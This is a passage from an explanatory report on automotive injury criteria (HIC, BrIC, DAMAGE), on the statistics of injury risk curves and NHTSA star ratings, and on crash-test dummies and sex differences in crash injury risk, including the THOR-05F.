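The team compared these values with the animals' injuries and estimated that the risk of an AIS4+ injury reaches 50 percent when CSDM is 0.49 or MPS is 0.89. A CSDM of 0.49 means that about half of the model brain has stretched by more than a quarter.

Such a model takes a powerful computer several hours to run, and crash laboratories want a number they can compute from sensor readings. So Takhounts and colleagues struck the heads of seven kinds of dummy with a pendulum in 190 tests, ran each recorded motion through the models, and looked for the sensor reading that best tracked the strain. Peak angular velocity accounted for 91 percent of the variation in CSDM, while peak linear acceleration and peak angular acceleration accounted for almost none.

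Across all dummies and directions in the pendulum tests, HIC15 accounted for only 8 percent of the variation in CSDM. When the team looked at one kind of blow on one type of dummy, the figure was mostly above 90 percent. So HIC tracks brain strain well when only the severity of the blow changes, but not when the type of blow changes. According to the team's fitted lines, a straight blow to the face with a HIC of 1,000 strained about a quarter of the brain beyond the threshold if the head had an inch of foam on it, but only about 1 percent if the head was bare. A padded blow has to be more energetic to reach the same HIC, which is presumably why it rotates the head more. A designer who adds padding until HIC is acceptable could still leave a good deal of strain in the brain.

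When the team added 223 car crash tests, in which heads turn in several directions at once, a single critical angular velocity no longer fitted so well. They went back to SIMon, rotated the head about one axis at a time, and found the velocity at which the strain reached the 50 percent risk level. These three critical values went into the Brain Injury Criterion:

BrIC = √[ (ωx / 66.25)² + (ωy / 56.45)² + (ωz / 42.87)² ]

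Each ω is the head's peak angular velocity about one axis, in radians per second. The x axis points forwards, so ωx measures tilting towards the shoulder. The y axis runs from side to side, so ωy measures nodding, and ωz measures turning left or right. Suppose a dummy's head reaches 20, 30 and 25 radians per second about the x, y and z axes. The ratios are 0.30, 0.53 and 0.58, and BrIC is about 0.84. On the risk curve that Takhounts and colleagues recommend, that corresponds to a roughly 30 percent chance of an AIS4+ brain injury.

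The criterion changed a good deal within two years. The first version, published in 2011 in *Kinematic Rotational Brain Injury Criterion (BRIC)* by Takhounts, Hasija and colleagues, summed a term for angular velocity and a term for angular acceleration, with different critical values for each dummy. In some data sets the two quantities were so closely correlated that the fitting procedure made one of them irrelevant. The critical acceleration was about 11,500 radians per second squared for one dummy and about 363,000 for college football players. The 2013 version dropped acceleration and used the same critical values for every dummy.

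### Objections to the scaling and the models

BrIC depends on the assumption that a severe injury in a monkey or a pig, once scaled, corresponds to a severe injury in a person. Takhounts and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how injury severity carries over between species. They limited the assumption to severe injuries. For milder ones, they lacked data on rotation, so they borrowed the spacing between severity grades from HIC, a criterion for linear acceleration. With that spacing, the BrIC for a 50 percent risk of an AIS3+ injury is 0.82 of the value for AIS4+, or about 0.87. American crash records suggested a ratio between 0.46 and 0.61, and Takhounts and colleagues allow engineers to use those figures instead. At the lowest ratio, a BrIC of about 0.49 would already mean a 50 percent risk of a serious brain injury.

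The dependence on models is harder to assess. The two brain models agreed almost perfectly on both strain measures, but their developers had checked them against the same cadaver measurements of pressure and brain movement, so the models could share the same errors. The choice of threshold also involved judgement. A strain threshold of 10 percent separated injured from uninjured animals better than 25 percent did, but the team chose 25 percent because its risk curves fitted better statistically.

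The critical velocities also sit awkwardly with Gennarelli's experiments:

| Movement of the head | Critical velocity in BrIC (radians per second) | Axonal injury in Gennarelli's animals |
|---|---|---|
| Turning left or right | 42.87 | Grade 2 in nine of ten |
| Nodding | 56.45 | Grade 0 or 1 in all nine |
| Tilting towards the shoulder | 66.25 | Grade 3 in eight of nine |

BrIC treats tilting as the safest direction, but tilting injured Gennarelli's animals the most. The comparison is loose because the animals' brains had a different shape from human brains, and Gennarelli matched accelerations across directions, whereas BrIC uses velocity. Still, if direction matters as much as both sources suggest, their different rankings of the directions are a problem.

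A simpler form of BrIC, with one critical velocity for all directions, predicted a 50 percent risk of concussion at 27.4 radians per second, close to the 28.3 that an earlier study had estimated from college football players with sensors in their helmets. This is the closest thing to a direct test on living people, but it is a weak one because the sensors estimated angular velocity indirectly, doctors don't diagnose concussion consistently, and athletes may tolerate more than the average driver.

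BrIC also uses the three peak velocities even if they occur at different moments, and it ignores how long the rotation lasts. In 2019, Lee Gabler, Jeff Crandall and Matthew Panzer proposed an alternative called DAMAGE, short for Diffuse Axonal Multi-Axis General Evaluation. It represents the brain as a mass that can move about all three axes and is held inside the skull by springs and dampers. The model takes the full record of the head's angular acceleration as input, and the mass's largest displacement is used to estimate the maximum strain in the brain. A mass on a spring responds to the change in velocity when a push is short and to the acceleration when it is long, so DAMAGE reproduces Holbourn's distinction without anyone having to choose between the two. But its designers fitted the stiffness and damping to a finite-element model, so DAMAGE summarizes such a model's predictions better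 than BrIC does without adding evidence about the strain at which living tissue fails.

A more basic objection applies to all of these criteria. Newman concluded in *Head Injury Criteria in Automotive Crash Testing* (1980) that there is no general relation between head motion and the injury inside the head, and that the concept of HIC was therefore invalid. BrIC and DAMAGE also start from head motion. They improve on HIC by tracking strain inside the brain, which is closer to the injury, although this strain is calculated rather than measured.

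### Why HIC has survived

King wrote in 2000 that neither the government nor researchers had accepted a substitute for HIC, despite its deficiencies. He thought finding a better criterion would require more animal research, which ethical concerns restrict.

HIC predicts skull fracture reasonably well. Mertz, Prasad and Nusholtz (1996), in *Head Injury Risk Assessment for Forehead Impacts*, analysed skull fractures in cadavers and found that HIC15 predicted fracture better than peak acceleration did, because it takes time into account. Even Newman counted this and the existence of risk curves in HIC's favour. A rotational criterion can't replace HIC for predicting fractures, since a hard, straight blow can crack a skull with hardly any rotation. Takhounts and colleagues present BrIC as a complement to HIC for this reason.

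Injuries in cars may have shifted towards the kind that HIC misses. Gennarelli told the workshop that over the previous 50 years, local brain injuries had become less common in vehicle accidents and diffuse ones more common, because air bags and other changes had made car interiors softer. Car makers have been designing to HIC for most of that time, so this is roughly the shift one would expect if they had succeeded in lowering the HIC scores they were judged by. Doctors have also become better at recognising mild brain injuries, which probably accounts for some of the change.

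The choice of criterion strongly affects helmet design. The European motorcycle helmet rule set a HIC limit of 2,400, while the Snell Memorial Foundation, an American body that certifies helmets, limited only peak acceleration and tested with harder impacts. Snell and a British laboratory compared two similar models from the same manufacturer, one certified to each standard, and each helmet failed the other standard's test. Workshop participants broadly agreed that HIC doesn't belong in helmet standards, although Snell sponsored the meeting and had an interest in that conclusion. The FIA's standard for racing helmets allowed a HIC of 3,500, a figure that Mellor admitted was not based on empirical evidence about injuries. Both HIC limits are far above the 1,000 that car rules used for an unprotected head.

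NHTSA has considered including head rotation in its car safety ratings. According to Laituri, Henry and colleagues at Ford, the agency asked for comments on an upgrade to the New Car Assessment Program, which gives cars their star ratings in the United States, and cited both HIC15 and BrIC as measures of head injury risk. The Ford team objected that NHTSA's risk curves for BrIC greatly overstate the rate of head injuries in real crashes. Takhounts and colleagues had themselves declined to propose a BrIC of 1.0 as a limit, because they first wanted to compare the criterion with real crashes and find out what happens when engineers optimise a restraint for BrIC alone, HIC alone, or both.

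## Risk curves that link crash measurements to injury severity

NHTSA uses injury risk curves to convert a crash-test dummy's readings into a new car's star rating. Most of these curves are less precise than they look, because they are based on a few dozen tests at most and each test provides little information about how much a body can withstand.

### What one test reveals

Banerjee, Choi and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Evaluations for Risk Assessment in Impact Injuries*, describe a widely used set of side-impact tests. Researchers ran each of 42 cadavers into a wall on a sled once, varying the speed, the padding and the use of air bags. Sensors recorded accelerations and forces at the chest and pelvis. The researchers then graded the rib fractures and organ damage on the AIS and classified each body as injured or uninjured. Complete records existed for 37 tests, 18 with an injury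 and 19 without. For each candidate criterion, a statistician has 37 readings, each labelled injured or uninjured, and looks for a function that gives the probability of injury at a given reading.

These tests only put bounds on a body's tolerance, the load at which the injury first occurs. If a cadaver's chest deflects by 40 mm and several ribs break, the tolerance is 40 mm or less, and statisticians call the result left-censored. If the ribs hold, the tolerance is above 40 mm and the result is right-censored. If researchers test the same body twice, and the ribs hold at 30 mm but break at 40 mm, the tolerance is between the two and the result is interval-censored. To get an exact value, researchers have to measure the deflection at the moment of the break.

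Whether an injury result should be treated as left-censored or exact depends on what the sensor measures. A chest can keep compressing after the first rib breaks, so the peak deflection is only an upper bound on the tolerance. But when a bone snaps under a load, the force on it usually stops rising, so the peak force is close to the force that broke it. Kent and Funk (2004), in *Data Censoring and Parametric Distribution Assignment*, reanalysed several published data sets, treating the injury results first as left-censored and then as exact, and the resulting curves were not similar. According to Banerjee and colleagues, treating injury results as exact tends to shift the curve towards higher loads. If the results are not actually exact, this shift overstates people's tolerance.

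### From logistic regression to survival analysis

For years many injury researchers fitted their curves by logistic regression, which assumes this shape:

P(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(a − bx))

Here x is the criterion, a sets the position of the curve and b sets its steepness. A computer searches for the values of a and b that make the observed yes-or-no outcomes most probable. For the thigh, NHTSA's *Consumer Information; New Car Assessment Program* (2008) gives a = 5.7949 and b = 0.5196, with the force in kilonewtons. At 10 kN the exponent is about 0.6 and the risk is about 35 percent, the figure that Eppinger's team reported for NHTSA's legal limit.

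Logistic regression treats each test only as injury or no injury. DeVogel (2019), a symposium paper that was not peer-reviewed, points out that this ignores information in interval-censored results. Logistic curves also never reach zero risk. NHTSA's neck formula, for example, gives a 3.8 percent risk of serious injury when Nij is zero, meaning there is no load on the neck. The agency had one rib deflection curve redone because it showed a risk at zero deflection.

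An older method, which Mertz and Weber published in 1982 in a study of a dummy of a three-year-old child, can't make use of exact values either. Survival analysis can. Medical statisticians use it to study how long patients live, and injury researchers put the load in the place of time. A common choice is the Weibull curve:

P(x) = 1 − e^(−(x/λ)^k)

The scale λ is the load at which 63 percent of subjects have the injury, and k sets the steepness. The risk is zero at zero load. Takhounts and colleagues (2011) fitted such a curve to CSDM, the fraction of the brain that stretches beyond a set limit, and found λ = 0.6162 and k = 2.7667. The curve gives a 30 percent risk of an AIS4+ brain injury at a CSDM of 0.425.

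In survival analysis, each test contributes a term based on what it showed about the body's tolerance. A body injured at 40 mm contributes P(40), the probability that its tolerance was 40 mm or less, and a body uninjured at 40 mm contributes 1 − P(40). A body uninjured at 30 mm but injured at 40 mm contributes P(40) − P(30), and an exact measurement of tolerance contributes the slope of the curve at that value. The fitted curve maximizes the product of these terms. If each body was tested once and the data record only whether it was injured, survival analysis uses the same information as logistic regression, and the two methods differ only in the curve shape they assume.

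Petitjean and Trosseille (2011), in *Statistical Simulations to Evaluate the Methods of the Construction of Injury Risk Curves*, tested five methods on 12,800 simulated data sets. They set the simulated subjects' tolerances, so they could compare each fitted curve with the true one. Survival analysis with a Weibull curve had the lowest error at every sample size from 10 to 50, including when the true tolerances followed a normal distribution. But with small samples and no exact tolerance values, the calculation sometimes failed to converge on a curve, and the paper has no recommendation for that case.

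BSI's technical specification *Procedure to construct injury risk curves* recommends survival analysis, based on a simulation study. It warns that otherwise the choice of statistical method could strongly influence the thresholds in regulations. Any formula fitted this way still assumes a shape for the risk curve. Di Domenico and Nusholtz (2003) also used the consistent threshold method, which assumes no shape, and considered body regions with more than one injury mechanism, where a single smooth curve may not describe the risk correctly.

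### The head curve

For the head, NHTSA's rating program uses a lognormal curve:

P(AIS3+) = Φ( (ln HIC15 − 7.45231) / 0.73998 )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. The formula assumes that the logarithm of people's tolerance follows a bell curve. Its centre, 7.45231, is the logarithm of 1,724, so half of all people would have a serious head injury at a HIC15 of 1,724. The American limit is 700, which has a logarithm of 6.551. Subtracting 7.45231 and dividing by 0.73998 gives −1.218, and about 11 percent of a bell curve lies below that point. If the curve is right, about one person in nine would therefore have a serious head injury in a crash like the test in a car that just meets the limit. At a HIC15 of 1,000, the same steps give 23 percent.

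In *A note on the head injury criterion (IHC)*, Hertz fitted several formulas to cadaver data on skull fractures, and the lognormal and Weibull gave similar results. NHTSA started from Hertz's curve for AIS2+ injuries and extended it to AIS3+ using real-world data on how common brain injuries of each severity are. In 1996, Mertz and colleagues updated their own skull fracture curve but did not change their brain injury curve because they had no new data on brain damage.

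NHTSA also applies the curve to cases the original tests did not cover. It uses the same formula for the dummy that represents a small woman, because it was unsure how to scale head tolerance to her size. For side impacts, it uses HIC36 instead of HIC15 in the formula, although the underlying drop tests struck the forehead. This is correct only if the head tolerates side and frontal blows equally well.

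Other organisations assign different risks to the same HIC15 value. The *AOP protocol 2025* (2025), a set of rules for scoring crash tests, lists HIC15 limits of 500 and 700 with the note "20% risk of injury ≥ AIS3". On the American curve, a HIC15 of 700 corresponds to a risk of only 11 percent.

### From four risks to a star rating

A crash can injure several parts of the body, and a car buyer wants one answer. In the frontal test that NHTSA described in 2008, a car hits a rigid barrier at 56 km/h with two dummies in the front seats. The agency works out a risk for the head, neck, chest and thigh of each dummy and combines them:

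P(joint) = 1 − (1 − p_head)(1 − p_neck)(1 − p_chest)(1 − p_femur)

Each bracket is the chance of escaping one injury. Multiplying the brackets gives the chance of escaping all four, and subtracting that product from 1 gives the chance of at least one injury.

Consider a car that meets every legal limit for the male dummy with 20 percent to spare. NHTSA's curves give these risks:

| Measurement | Reading | Risk of injury |
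|---|---|---|
| HIC15 | 560 | 6% |
| Nij | 0.8 | 16% |
| Chest deflection | 50.4 mm | 27% |
| Force in the femur | 8 kN | 16% |

The joint risk is 52 percent, which matches the figure NHTSA gives for such a car. The agency awards five stars for a risk below 10 percent, four below 15, three below 20, two below 40 and one for anything higher. This car easily meets the legal requirements but would get one star. The average risk for the driver in real cars was much lower, falling from 30 percent for 1995 models to 15 percent for 2008 models. NHTSA took 15 percent as the baseline for the new ratings.

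The neck formula gives a risk of 3.8 percent even at zero load. That is more than a third of the 10 percent allowed for a five-star car, and designers cannot reduce it.

Multiplying the four chances of avoiding injury is valid only if the injuries are independent, meaning that, at given readings, people with a broken rib are no more or less likely to have a broken thigh. This is doubtful because a frail person is more likely than a robust one to break both at the same readings. The injuries therefore probably often occur in the same people, so fewer people are hurt in total than the formula predicts. For the car in the table, the risk could be as low as 27 percent if everyone with another injury also had a chest injury, or as high as 66 percent if nobody had more than one of the injuries.

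Assuming that injuries are independent can also change which car looks safer. Suppose one car has a 4 percent risk in each of four regions, and another has 14 percent in one region and almost none in the others. The formula gives the first car 15.1 percent and three stars, and the second about 14 percent and four stars. If the injuries overlapped completely, the first car's true risk would be 4 percent and it should get five stars. Real injuries presumably fall somewhere between independence and complete overlap, but NHTSA's notice contains no data on how far they overlap.

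To get an overall score, NHTSA averages the driver's and passenger's injury risks, divides by the 15 percent baseline, and weights frontal crashes by 5/12, side crashes by 4/12 and rollovers by 3/12. General Motors wanted to weight the seats by how often people sit in them. NHTSA refused because car makers would then have less reason to protect rear-seat passengers, even though the rear dummy generally had the higher injury risk in the side test.

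Euro NCAP, the European rating program, avoids the independence assumption by awarding points. According to *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*, a car that scores zero for a critical region such as the head or chest can't get five stars, however well it does elsewhere. But points are not probabilities, so a buyer can't use them to tell how much more likely an injury is in one car than in another.

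### How uncertain the curves are

Banerjee and colleagues had 37 specimens, more than the 10 to 30 they say is usual in injury studies. Researchers normally draw a 95 percent confidence band around a curve. If they repeated the experiment 100 times, about 95 of the bands should contain the true curve. Researchers don't repeat cadaver experiments that many times, so Banerjee's team simulated repetition. They treated the curve from all 37 tests as the truth, drew 10,000 random subsets of 10, 20 and 30 tests, and checked how well each subset's band covered that curve.

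With 10 tests, the bands covered on average 69 to 87 percent of the part of the curve below a 33 percent risk, depending on the criterion. With 30 tests, they covered 80 to 99 percent, but the team acknowledges that a subset of 30 out of 37 is bound to resemble the full set. The bands are therefore often too narrow, and some of the worst results for small samples are in the low-risk part of the curve, where a regulator is most likely to set a limit.

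The CSDM curve, for example, came from 114 animal experiments, a large number for the field. The standard error was only 7 percent of the estimate for λ, but 37 percent for the steepness k. At a CSDM of 0.2, the fitted curve gives a risk of about 4 percent. Changing k by one standard error in either direction, with λ fixed, gives a risk anywhere from 1 to 13 percent. The experiments therefore located the middle of the curve fairly well but left the risk at low loads quite uncertain.

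Age makes a large difference too. Many cadavers come from old people, whose bones are weaker than those of the average driver. NHTSA's chest curve includes age as a covariate, an extra variable in the formula:

P(AIS3+) = 1 / (1 + e^(12.597 − 0.05861 × age − 1.568 × D^0.4612))

D is the dummy's chest deflection in millimetres. NHTSA sets the age to 35, roughly the average for drivers. At a deflection of 50 mm, the formula gives a 26 percent risk of serious chest injury for a 35-year-old and 68 percent for a 65-year-old. A star rating for a frontal crash therefore reflects a 35-year-old's risk of chest injury, and an older buyer cannot tell this from the label.

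NHTSA mostly uses geometry to adjust its risk curves for body size. It scales the chest curve for the small woman by 0.817, the ratio of her chest depth to the average man's, and the thigh curve by 0.68, based on the ratio of thigh circumferences. Neither factor accounts for bone strength, but for her pelvis the agency used a curve that allows for women's lower bone tolerance.

Researchers derived the neck injury curves by pairing injuries in pigs with a dummy's readings in matching tests. The tests covered tension, and NHTSA assumed that a neck tolerates about as much compression.

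Risk curves for dummies have to link the dummy's readings to injuries seen in cadavers. Researchers usually test a dummy under the same conditions as the cadavers and pair its reading with their injuries. If three cadavers go through the same impact and one breaks its ribs, all three get the same dummy reading, but one is recorded as injured and two as uninjured. Yoganandan, Banerjee and Pintar (2015), in *Age-Infusion Approach to Derive Injury Risk Curves for Dummies*, object that this method does not directly account for each cadaver's age, and propose building age into the dummy's readings. Laituri and colleagues instead derived a function that converts the dummy's chest deflection into a cadaver's.

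Each risk curve applies to only one model of dummy. Takhounts and colleagues found that a value of 0.68 on the 2011 version of the brain criterion corresponded to a 1 percent risk of an AIS3+ brain injury when measured on one dummy and an 8 percent risk when measured on another.

NHTSA sometimes overrides the statistics. It had separate AIS3+ and AIS4+ curves for the chest in side impacts, but nobody had adjusted them to match injury rates in real crashes. So it used the AIS4+ curve and treated the result as the AIS3+ risk, which lowers the estimated risk at every deflection. The lower estimates may well be closer to the truth, but they no longer represent the injury severity measured in the experiments.

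### Lasting disability

Critics object that these curves give too little weight to lasting disability, because the AIS emphasises threat to life. A broken facial bone often counts as minor or moderate, though it can disfigure someone permanently. Takhounts and colleagues assign one kind of brain injury grade 3 if the patient is unconscious for up to six hours and grade 4 if it is longer. They also note that a brain injury can change a person's thinking, language and emotions in ways that are not readily apparent, and the time spent unconscious doesn't measure these changes.

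One remedy is to use curves for less severe injuries. NHTSA's earlier star ratings used AIS4+ curves, and the 2008 scheme moved to AIS3+ to cover more common injuries. The agency used AIS2+ for the thigh and knee. Most knee injuries in the underlying tests were kneecaps broken into several pieces, an injury that is rarely fatal but often causes long-term disability. The air bag maker Autoliv commented that preventing knee, thigh and hip injuries would save society a good deal of money but few lives. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety supported a criterion for these injuries but urged NHTSA to concentrate its research on serious injuries and deaths.

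Lowering the grade for one body region makes the joint risk formula count a shattered kneecap as much as a serious brain injury, so the result doesn't consistently measure either threat to life or disability. The same grade of injury is also more life-threatening for some people than for others. NHTSA used an AIS2+ curve for the small woman's pelvis in side impacts, and set her age at 56, because older people die of pelvic fractures more often than younger people.

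A more thorough remedy is to grade disability separately. Trauma researchers developed the Functional Capacity Index to estimate how much function a person with a given injury will have lost a year later. A risk curve for disability would need that kind of outcome for each test, and a cadaver can't provide it. Researchers can only record which bone broke and then use outcomes in living patients with the same fracture to estimate how well the person would have walked.

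## Crash test dummies and the bodies they represent

A crash test dummy represents a person of one size. American frontal tests mostly use dummies modeled on an average-sized man and a small woman, although people of every size, age and weight ride in cars. Crash records suggest that women suffer moderate injuries more often than men in similar crashes, especially to the legs. Researchers disagree about how much of this gap comes from women's bodies and how much from the cars they drive.

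### What a dummy reproduces

A dummy has to move and deform roughly as a person would, or its sensors will measure the wrong loads. Designers try to match a person's size, distribution of mass, joint movement and the stiffness of parts such as the chest. They call this resemblance biofidelity, and they check it by putting dummies and cadavers through the same impacts and comparing the forces and movements.

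Laboratories crash the same dummy many times, and two dummies of the same model should give nearly the same readings, so the parts also have to be tougher and more uniform than a human body. This can conflict with biofidelity. NHTSA's *Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research* (2026), a report to Congress, describes problems with the WorldSID-05F, a new small female dummy for side impacts. Its chest did not respond enough like a woman's, and its pelvic bones did not stay in place inside the artificial flesh. The first redesigned parts were not durable, so the engineers had to start again with a different rib material.

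Dummies also have no muscles to tense before a crash, and their artificial flesh doesn't bruise or tear. NHTSA is still studying how much the ribs, internal organs and breast tissue each contribute to how a real chest responds.

A dummy's ribs do not become brittle with age, so engineers have to account for age in the risk curve. This changes the estimated risk at a given deflection but not the deflection measured in the dummy, although an older person's chest might well deflect differently in the same crash.

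### Scaling a man down to a small woman

The standard dummy for frontal crashes is the Hybrid III, which descends from a General Motors design of the 1970s. The version that represents an average man is 5 feet 9 inches tall (175 cm) and weighs 170 pounds (77 kg), according to the podcast *America needs fat dummies* (2026). Real drivers are heavier. The men among the 10,941 drivers in *BMI and Risk of Serious Upper Body Injury Following Motor Vehicle Crashes* weighed 85 kg on average.

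Dealership Guy's *Transportation Department debuts more accurate female crash test dummy* (2025) reports that the small female dummy is 4 feet 11 inches tall (150 cm) and weighs 108 pounds (49 kg). It represents a woman at the 5th percentile, so only about one woman in twenty is smaller. The average woman in the same sample of drivers was 14 cm taller and 19 kg heavier. The dummies were meant to cover the extremes of body size. NHTSA explains that early designers concentrated on a dummy of a midsize man, then scaled it down to represent a small woman and up to represent a large man.

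NHTSA scales a man's injury limits to a small woman by multiplying his chest deflection limit by 0.817 and his thigh force limit by 0.68. If two chests have the same shape and material, pushing each one in by the same fraction of its depth should strain the ribs equally, so the man's deflection limit of 63 mm becomes about 51 mm for her. Force scales differently because a bone spreads a load over its cross-section, whose area shrinks with the square of the bone's width. The thigh factor is therefore roughly the square of 0.82, which reduces the man's limit of 10 kN to 6.8 kN.

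This reasoning assumes that a small woman is a scaled-down man. If her thigh bone were also 10 percent weaker for its size, the equivalent limit would be about 6.1 kN. Christopher O'Connor, the head of the dummy maker Humanetics, points out that a woman's pelvis is more rounded than a man's and doesn't hold the seat belt the same way. Humanetics' *A Crash Test Dummy Built for Women Wins Top Global Innovation Award* (2026) also lists differences in bone density, neck strength and distance from the steering wheel. The company has a commercial interest in these differences because it sells a dummy designed around them, but they are all plausible.

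If a car passes a frontal crash test, a dummy of a certain size, sitting in a certain position, registered loads below the limits in that crash. The claim that real people would be similarly safe is empirical, and could be true for some bodies and false for others. In the same way, a robot safety limit based on volunteers in a pain experiment has to hold for everyone who works near the robot.

### Women's injuries in real crashes

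Bose and colleagues examined this claim in 2011 using US records of 45,445 drivers who crashed between 1998 and 2008. Centrum.cz's *Proč nás auta chrání hůř*, a Czech summary of the research, reports that a belted woman's odds of severe injury were 47 percent higher than a belted man's in a comparable crash (95 percent confidence interval 28 to 70 percent). Bose's team attributed women's leg injuries to their shorter stature and seating position, which make standard restraints less effective.

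Jason Forman's team at the University of Virginia then studied about 31,000 belted occupants in frontal crashes. The university's *New Cars Are Safer* reports that women had 73 percent higher odds of serious injury than men, after the researchers controlled for collision severity, age, height, body mass index and the car's model year. The gap was larger for less severe injuries. *Sex-Based Differences in Odds of Motor Vehicle Crash Injury Outcomes* (Craig, Atwood and colleagues, 2026) reports that Forman's team found women had 2.4 times men's odds of an AIS2+ injury and 3.8 times their odds of an ankle injury.

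These figures compare odds, although press releases often call them risks. The odds are the chance of an injury divided by the chance of escaping it. If 10 percent of men had a serious injury and women's odds were 73 percent higher, 16 percent of women would have one, an increase in risk of about 60 percent. Odds and risk are nearly the same when injuries are rare, as in Craig's data, where only about 2 percent of occupants had a serious injury.

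Researchers can compare women's and men's risk of dying in a crash by looking at drivers and passengers in the same car. They count how often female drivers died relative to the passengers beside them, do the same for male drivers with similar passengers, and divide one ratio by the other. The passengers' deaths help account for how severe the crashes were. Kahane used this method among others in a 2013 analysis for NHTSA, and estimated that a woman's risk of death was 17 percent higher than that of a man of the same age. But the analysis covered cars from the previous 50 model years, most of which had no air bags.

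The gap in fatality risk between women and men is much smaller in newer cars. *Female Crash Fatality Risk Relative to Males for Similar Physical Impacts* (Noh, Atwood and colleagues, 2022) estimated it at 18.3 percent for models from 1960 to 2009 and 6.3 percent for models from 2010 to 2020. NHTSA puts the figure at 2.9 percent for models from 2015 to 2020.

Estimates for narrow groups are less certain. *Female vs. male relative fatality risk in fatal motor vehicle crashes* estimates that belted female drivers aged about 25 had a 4.7 percent higher fatality risk than similar men in crashes between 2010 and 2020, but the confidence interval runs from 16 percent lower to 17 percent higher. The same paper gives a gap of around 20 percent for all women aged 20 to 40. Those crashes include many older cars, which may explain part of the difference from NHTSA's figures for new models.

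### How much of the gap comes from the cars

Men and women tend to drive different vehicles and have different crashes. In the records Craig and colleagues analysed, about 16 percent of the men were in pickup trucks, compared with 5 percent of the women. When two vehicles collided, 61 percent of the women and 56 percent of the men were in the lighter one. Women are also more often in the car that another driver hits from behind or from the side. Forman's team did not adjust for vehicle type or weight.

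In *Injury risks and crashworthiness benefits for females and males*, Brumbelow and Jermakian (2021) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which runs its own crash tests, tried to remove these differences. They kept only frontal crashes in which an air bag deployed and a mismatch in vehicle size or weight probably had little effect, such as single-vehicle crashes, according to IIHS's *Vehicle choice, crash differences help explain greater injury risks for women*.

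The ratios of women's odds to men's then all fell. For serious injuries other than those to the arms and legs, the ratio was 0.98, or nearly equal odds, although the confidence interval of 0.56 to 1.7 allows for a sizeable difference either way. Women still had 2.23 times men's odds of an injury of at least moderate severity, and most of the excess was in the arms and legs. In side crashes, no difference was statistically significant once the researchers controlled for the crash. Craig and colleagues cite the 0.98 as if it covered all serious injuries, which makes the result look more reassuring than it is.

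Whether these adjustments are appropriate depends on the question. Someone who wants to know if a limit suits women's bodies should compare men and women in the same car and the same crash. A road safety agency also has to consider injuries that women suffer because their cars are light. Adjusting for height is more awkward, because if short drivers hurt their legs by sitting closer to the dashboard, the adjustment hides a problem that a better restraint could fix.

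Craig and colleagues made the broadest recent comparison of injury risk in women and men. They combined 22 years of American crash records and fitted 150 statistical models, one for each combination of 25 injury outcomes and six crash types. Each model adjusted for up to 22 other factors, including the vehicle's weight and body type. Women had significantly higher odds of injury in 39 models and men in none. Chance alone would produce about four significant results in each direction if there were no real difference. The count somewhat overstates the evidence because the models overlap, and the team had to statistically estimate at least one relevant missing variable for about 68 percent of the occupants.

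The gap also shrinks as the injuries become more severe. These are Craig's results for frontal crashes:

| Injury | Women's odds relative to men's | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or worse, any body region | 1.46 | Yes |
| Moderate or worse, legs and feet | 1.62 | Yes |
| Serious or worse, any body region | 1.16 | No |
| Fatal | 0.82 | No |

The increase was largest for the foot and ankle, where NHTSA reports 128 percent higher odds of at least a moderate injury for women in frontal crashes. The gap in leg injuries therefore remains after adjusting for the vehicle in both IIHS's and NHTSA's research, but its cause is less clear. Height was not significantly associated with injury in 86 percent of the results. This is some evidence against the idea that women's injuries differ only because of size, and so against relying on a scaled-down male dummy to detect them.

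NHTSA's frontal star rating counts the force in the thigh but nothing below the knee, so a car could get five stars even if the driver's ankles would break in the crash. In *Relationship between Vehicle Safety Ratings and Drivers’ Injury Severity*, Fu and Lee (2022) found that women in Maryland were more likely than men to be seriously injured in cars with the same number of stars.

### Older, heavier and very young occupants

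Age makes a bigger difference than sex. In Kahane's analysis, the risk of death from similar impacts rose by 3.11 percent for each year of age, so about five years of ageing raise the risk as much as the 17 percent average gap between women and men. Compounded over 54 years, the increase makes a 75-year-old about five times as likely to die as a 21-year-old, the figure that *Younger Women More Likely to Die in Car Crashes* (2013) gives for men. For women the factor is about four. The gap between the sexes closes with age, and women aged 65 to 74 had a slightly lower risk than men of the same age.

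Craig's team also found that a BMI of 30 or more was often associated with significantly higher odds of injury, especially in frontal crashes. About a fifth of the occupants in their data had a BMI that high, but the dummy that represents an average man has a BMI of about 25.

Craig's study left out children under 13, so it can't extend this comparison to them. Small children ride in separate child seats, which regulators test. Jalopnik's *Car Seat Manufacturers Face New Testing Regulations To Keep Kids Safer* describes American rules due in December 2026, which add a side-impact test in which a door pushes inward, for seats that hold children of up to 40 pounds. A child will also have to weigh at least 26.5 pounds, up from 20, before riding facing forward.

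### The THOR-05F

In November 2025 the American government released the design of the THOR-05F, a new frontal-crash dummy representing a small woman. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils Design* (2025) describes its shape and response as based on female bodies, and says it has more than 150 sensors and takes three times as many injury measurements as current dummies. The dummy can measure loads on the lower legs, where the evidence of unequal protection is strongest.

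The THOR-05F dummy took a decade to design. *NHTSA's THOR-05F Development Update* (Hutter, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2026) reports that NHTSA and Humanetics built three prototypes between 2015 and 2018. Parts and sensors in the early version's chest broke during rear-seat tests at 56 km/h, so engineers redesigned the chest. NHTSA then checked the consistency of the dummies' readings in more than 570 tests at its own laboratory and three others, and had no concerns about the results.

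The THOR-05F has no official role yet. American frontal crash rules still require the small Hybrid III, and the Federal Register's *Anthropomorphic Test Devices; HIII 5th Percentile Female Test Dummy; Incorporation by Reference* (2025) updated that dummy's specification ten months before the announcement. The government will consider the THOR-05F for star ratings and legal tests after it issues a final rule. Despite its headline, NBC News' *Federal government to require car companies to use female crash test dummies* reported that new-car tests were unlikely to use the dummy before 2027 or 2028. NHTSA's *Anthropomorphic Test Devices; THOR 50th Percentile Adult Male Test Dummy* (2023) proposed a male counterpart, and in 2026 the agency was still considering comments on the proposal.

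The larger gap is that NHTSA has not finished the injury criteria. Without them, an engineer can read the force on the dummy's ankle but can't say how likely a fracture is. NHTSA is running matched tests on the THOR-05F and the bodies of small women, so the new limits should depend much less on scaling from men. The agency also plans to crash the same car models with the old and new dummies and compare the risks they indicate. If the results differ, the comparison alone won't show which dummy's estimate is wrong.

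Europe may move at a similar pace. The Russian site Rambler reported in *Euro NCAP внедрит новые манекены для краш-тестов к 2029 году* that Euro NCAP plans to introduce the small THOR dummy by 2029.

### Average women and computer models

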